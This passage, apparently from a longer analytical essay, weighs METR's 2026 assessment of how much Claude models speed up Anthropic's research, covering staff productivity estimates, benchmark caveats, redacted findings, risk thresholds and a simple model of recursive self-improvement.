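| Benchmark scores growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | METR, from Anthropic's data and index |
| Models improving about twice as fast overall | METR's judgment |

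The share of research that Claude leads is a better guide to progress than the share of code it writes. But Anthropic used Claude models to rate that research, which people still supervised.

Staff estimates of their own productivity are weaker evidence still. In October, Anthropic's employees estimated their gain at about 12 times, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR called these answers very weak evidence. Like the respondents in METR's survey of technical workers, the staff may have counted work they would not have started without AI.

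In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work. A company that only checks whether AI can replace its researchers could miss that AI is already speeding up their research.

METR examined Anthropic's data and interviewed its staff from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the pace in October 2026 was double that of March 2024 to October 2025. METR was confident that a faster increase in computing power was not the cause, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

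If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. A company-wide gain of that size doesn't rule out much larger gains for individuals. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about 1.85 times as fast. Nobody has shown that the work divides this way, and 12 times is probably too high.

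This is the best evidence against the premise that large gains are missing. But the 1.9 figure comes from Anthropic's version of an index of benchmark scores, so it mainly measures progress on tasks that are easy to check. METR acknowledges that the index may overstate real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Benchmark scores made Claude 3.7 Sonnet look more useful to maintainers than it was, and they could also make Anthropic's research look faster than it is.

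Outsiders can't resolve this because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

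Anthropic's official judgments were more cautious. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, the company wrote that the model was well below its human researchers, that its contribution to research speed was in line with current trends, and that the company had found no sustained doubling of that speed. METR's estimate also covers unreleased models that Anthropic finished training after that date, so the two assessments don't flatly contradict each other.

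Assessments differ on how close Anthropic was to its own warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic still did not say so in its November system card, which annoyed Mowshowitz (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

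The same blogger, writing as Zvi, concluded from METR's assessment that progress was several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The comparison is loose because the scenario's multiplier of 1.5 for early 2026 applies to progress on algorithms, whereas METR estimated how fast models improve overall, partly from more computing power. Still, a doubling of pace at a leading laboratory is much closer to what Kokotajlo's group predicted than the 19 percent slowdown in METR's trial. In the earlier illustration, if such a doubling has a probability of 0.5 when transformative AI is near and 0.2 when it is not, the forecast rises from 13 percent to about 27 percent. These probabilities are again invented, but they show that later evidence can more than cancel the effect of METR's trial.

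### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

A company that doubles its pace once and stays there would reach its goals sooner, but it would not have the runaway progress that AI 2027 describes. Runaway progress requires better models to speed up research enough that the next improvement comes even faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on METR's website, discusses a new paper that models this feedback and examines whether it could be strong enough to sustain itself.

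A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let *r* be the number of times AI capability doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so that research goes twice as fast whenever capability doubles. Then

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last doubling = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

The numerator accounts for good ideas getting harder to find, so each doubling needs more research than the one before. The 2 in the denominator accounts for the AI now working twice as fast. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes about 8.5 months and the one after that 6. If *r* is 0.5, the second doubling takes 24 months and the third 48. Progress keeps accelerating only if *r* is greater than 1.

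METR's estimate of a doubled pace isn't enough to determine *r*, because it covers a single change of speed at a company where, by METR's account, people still did most of the research with AI's help. Anthropic's need for computing power to run experiments could also slow the loop, because better models don't automatically bring more chips. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.
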